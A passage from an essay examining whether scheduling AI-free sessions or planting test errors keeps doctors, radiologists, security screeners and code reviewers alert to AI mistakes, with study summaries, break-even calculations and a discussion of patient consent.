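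An audit of unaided work would be slow to reveal a problem in any one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 830 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 830 after it. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could audit a whole department this way, but it couldn't use the results to decide which doctors needed an AI-free week.

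*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. It recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced, and considering removing it if performance suffers. It adds that a "washout" period without AI might be needed to measure the AI's influence on doctors, not to restore their attention. It sets no schedule of AI-free sessions.

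*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises that ultrasound training should preserve the ability to scan and interpret without AI. It acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, so the advice is a precaution.

Some specialists would rather not withhold the AI at all. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) argue that trainees should learn to work with it, including in simulations where the AI and the doctor disagree. These simulations plant errors in a safe setting, so they address complacency more directly than AI-free sessions, in which trainees can't practise catching the AI's mistakes. Unaided practice still helps trainees prepare for system failures, and a trainee who has never found polyps alone may be poorly prepared to disagree with the AI.

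Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies and on the curriculum, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that deskilling currently has no established solution.

### Reading scans before or after the AI

Radiologists can make an initial unaided judgement more easily than endoscopists can, because a scan stays on the screen. In second-reader mode, the radiologist interprets the scan before seeing the AI's marks, whereas in concurrent mode the marks are visible from the start.

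*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pools studies of second-reader and concurrent AI assistance for finding small growths in lung scans. Second-reader mode added an average of 78 seconds per scan, while concurrent mode saved 11 seconds. Neither change was statistically significant, so the true figures could be quite different. If each scan did take 78 seconds longer, a radiologist who read 40 such scans a day would need another 52 minutes.

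The review argues that reading a scan before seeing the AI's marks preserves radiologists' diagnostic skill, since they can't "unsee" marks that are already there. That is plausible, but reading times can't show whether it is true. Radiologists who know that the AI will check every scan might also search less carefully the first time. To find out, researchers could have one group read first and another read with the marks already showing for several months, and then give both groups scans that the AI had read wrongly.

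*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of brain scans, shows how researchers can set up such a test set.

The aneurysm study included ten cases in which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Nine readers, from trainees to specialists, looked at the AI's marks before the original images and didn't know how many would be false. The researchers first showed them five correct AI findings to build their trust. Each reader saw half of the cases with AI and half without, then returned for a second session at least four weeks later.

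The design schedules access to AI, as do randomised trials in colonoscopy, but these studies compare aided cases with unaided ones to measure how AI affects people's answers. A test of withholding as a remedy for poor monitoring would compare performance on aided cases between people who had recently worked without AI and people who hadn't.

### Fictional threats in airport X-ray images

The best-known example of planted test items is threat image projection in airport security. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was fictional, and those who clear the bag see a message that they missed it. This method doesn't require withholding any equipment, and the bag still gets its normal check.

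Performance triggers are hard to use in most real work because there are too few failures to score. The method solves this problem by adding artificial ones. It takes about 15 threats to tell a good monitor from a poor one, and a screener would see that many in about 750 bags if the software added a threat to one bag in 50. A screener who saw only real bombs would probably not see 15 in a whole career.

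Planted threats could keep screeners searching, because people who expect to find something have a reason to look. Screeners also learn from the feedback about misses they would otherwise never discover, so complacency is less likely to persist.

Whether this counters complacency about automation depends on when the organisers insert the fictional threats. Some scanners have software that draws a box around suspicious objects. If it also draws boxes around the fictional ones, a screener who follows the boxes will score well without searching. To test how well screeners supervise the software, the organisers have to insert some threats after it has finished its analysis, so that they appear without a box. But too many unboxed threats would make screeners think the software is worse than it is, and they might open a lot of harmless bags.

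Screeners who see the same library of images for years may also come to recognise the pictures, or the slightly artificial way they appear in a bag. Their scores would rise without them getting better at finding real threats. A fair evaluation would test screeners on new objects that the software misses and count false alarms as well as detections.

Teams that monitor computer networks could use the same idea. Organisers could replay the harmless traces of a past attack with an AI label marking them as safe, and see whether an analyst objects. The fake phishing emails that many companies send their staff are related, but they test the recipients, not the analysts who supervise an automated filter.

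### Reviewing code and text written by AI

Withholding AI from a programmer can mean having them write some code by hand instead of reviewing what an AI has written, or having them review code without help from an AI reviewer. Writing by hand is closer to the original experiments, in which people took over the automated task itself.

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) connect this work to Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants. They describe a shift from producing work to evaluating it, based on studies of early coding assistants. Programmers spent long periods checking suggestions, and some found errors harder to see in code they hadn't written. In one of these studies, people with an assistant failed to finish their tasks more often than people with ordinary autocomplete. Current systems are far more capable, so those results are weak evidence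 about today's productivity, but reviewers still have to understand code that someone else produced. Most of the remedies Simkute and colleagues propose are changes to the tools, such as continuous feedback and a clearer division of tasks.

A randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic comes closer to testing unaided work. Lenharo reports that 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with access to the web and to instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

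A trial tested this effect, which is relevant to reviewers because their job is to find errors. It suggests that people learn more about how something can go wrong when they write it themselves. However, the trial measured what people learned from one task. It didn't test whether experienced reviewers catch more AI errors if they write code by hand one day a week, so a proposal to give them AI-free days goes well beyond the trial's evidence.

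A software company could run that test fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign some reviewers to write some changes by hand each week, then plant known bugs in AI-written changes and count how many each group caught. It would need to remove the planted bugs automatically so that any the reviewers missed never reached customers. The company should also include a group that only gets feedback on missed bugs, since feedback would cost much less than having reviewers write code by hand.

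The evidence for people who review decisions is less direct. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a reason to practise the tasks manually before the system fails, but it doesn't show that practice would have made the accountants better at spotting the system's mistakes.

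### When withholding pays for itself

Withholding loses the AI's benefit on some cases, and makes up for it only if people catch more AI errors on the rest. Suppose that 1,000 cases each contain one problem, and that:

- a person working alone catches 75% of the problems;
- a person working with the AI normally catches 30% of those it misses;
- if the AI is withheld from 10% of cases, that figure doubles to 60% on the other 90%.

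These numbers are hypothetical. A doubling is generous because it is about as large as the improvement in the original single-return experiment, which later studies failed to repeat. The calculation also assumes that people accept everything the AI correctly finds.

| Share of problems the AI catches | Caught with AI always on | Caught with AI withheld from 10% | Change | Detection of AI misses needed to break even |
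|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 860 | 903 | +43 | 36% |
| 90% | 930 | 939 | +9 | 50% |
| 95% | 965 | 957 | −8 | 78% |
| 99% | 993 | 971 | −22 | Impossible |

If an AI catches 80% of problems, even a small improvement in supervision is worthwhile. If it catches 99%, it misses only ten in 1,000 cases, while a person working without it misses about one in four. Withholding the AI from 100 of those cases would therefore lead to about 25 misses. Even if the person then caught every AI error in the other 900, the total caught would be only 975, compared with 990 for the AI alone.

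In general, let *r* be the share of problems the AI catches, *m* the share a person catches alone, *d*₀ and *d*₁ the detection rates for the AI's misses without and with withholding, and *w* the share of cases withheld. Withholding pays if

(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀) > *w*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*₀ − *m*).

The left side is the number of extra AI errors caught, and the right side is the loss on the withheld cases, both as a share of all problems. Withholding the AI on fewer cases reduces the loss. If withholding still doubled detection from 30% to 60%, the 99% AI could be off for about one case in 80 before the loss outweighed the gain. So little unaided work seems unlikely to change how anyone looks at the other 79.

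A session without AI is less likely to improve monitoring when problems are rare. If one scan in 100 contains a problem and the AI catches 99% of them, it misses one problem in every 10,000 scans. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would encounter a miss once every 200 working days on average. Any extra alertness from the session would have to last for months without the radiologist catching an AI error to reinforce it.

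Withholding the AI might also keep people ready for times when it is unavailable, a concern that Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire raises in the Science Media Centre collection. Suppose the AI is down for 1% of cases, and regular practice keeps unaided detection at 75% when it would otherwise fall to 69%. Practice would then catch 0.6 more problems per 1,000 cases. But people would miss about 21 problems if the 95% AI were withheld from 100 of those cases for practice. Practice for outages therefore needs to be brief, or to use old cases with known answers, unless an outage would be unusually long or dangerous.

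As an AI gets better, planting errors or asking people to make a first judgement without it becomes more attractive than withholding it, because people still get its help. Running the AI silently as a backup during "AI-free" cases, like the backup suggested for the gauges, would also prevent most of the loss from withholding it.

In colonoscopy, whether withholding AI is worthwhile depends on which estimate of its benefit one accepts. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, switching it off for one patient in ten would mean finding adenomas in eight fewer patients per 1,000. To make up for that, the detection rate with AI would have to rise by about 0.9 points among the other 900. A trial would need roughly 50,000 patients in each group to detect such a small rise reliably, so a hospital is unlikely ever to know from its own figures whether its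 AI-free days have made up for the detections lost.

### Consent and harm to patients

A patient who has a colonoscopy without AI loses the benefit of its assistance, while any resulting improvement in the doctor's attention helps other patients later. Hospitals already accept a similar arrangement when trainees learn on real patients, but they supervise the trainees and usually tell the patient.

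Patients in the Polish trial were not asked for individual consent. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the ethics approval waived it because the device was approved and minimally invasive, and the project aimed to improve the quality of screening. They add that colonoscopy with and without AI are both part of routine care. This reasoning is sound as long as doctors don't know which is better for patients, but it would not justify withholding an aid that had been shown to save lives.

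*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and AI also leads doctors to remove about 11 to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless. A patient examined on an AI-free day may miss a useful detection but may also avoid an unnecessary procedure.

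The benefit also varies between doctors. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists, found no additional benefit from AI. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest in their reply to the letters that trials may exaggerate the benefit because regular use of AI has made the doctors in them worse at working without it. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

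Withholding AI could harm other patients more. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, AI did not significantly raise the overall detection rate, but an exploratory analysis found a gain of 7.9 percentage points among patients with a positive stool test. Less experienced doctors also benefited, as they did in Norway. Trainees probably need unaided practice most, but their patients also most need the AI. A hospital could show the AI's marks only to a supervising doctor, who would point out anything the trainee missed before the trainee moved on.

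Choosing when to withhold AI might also reduce the harm. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. In a doctor's first three procedures of the day, the detection rate was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without. In later procedures it was 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI-free sessions late in the day would do patients very little harm. However, the finding comes from a secondary analysis, and patients with later appointments may differ from those seen earlier.

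A hospital that schedules AI-free sessions should at least tell patients beforehand and exclude anyone known to benefit from the AI. Letting patients switch to an AI day would respect their choice but make the two groups harder to compare. If a trial shows that AI prevents cancer deaths, hospitals should keep it on for patients and have doctors practice without it on recorded videos, unless research has by then shown that AI-free sessions help doctors catch enough of the AI's mistakes to prevent more deaths than the sessions cause.
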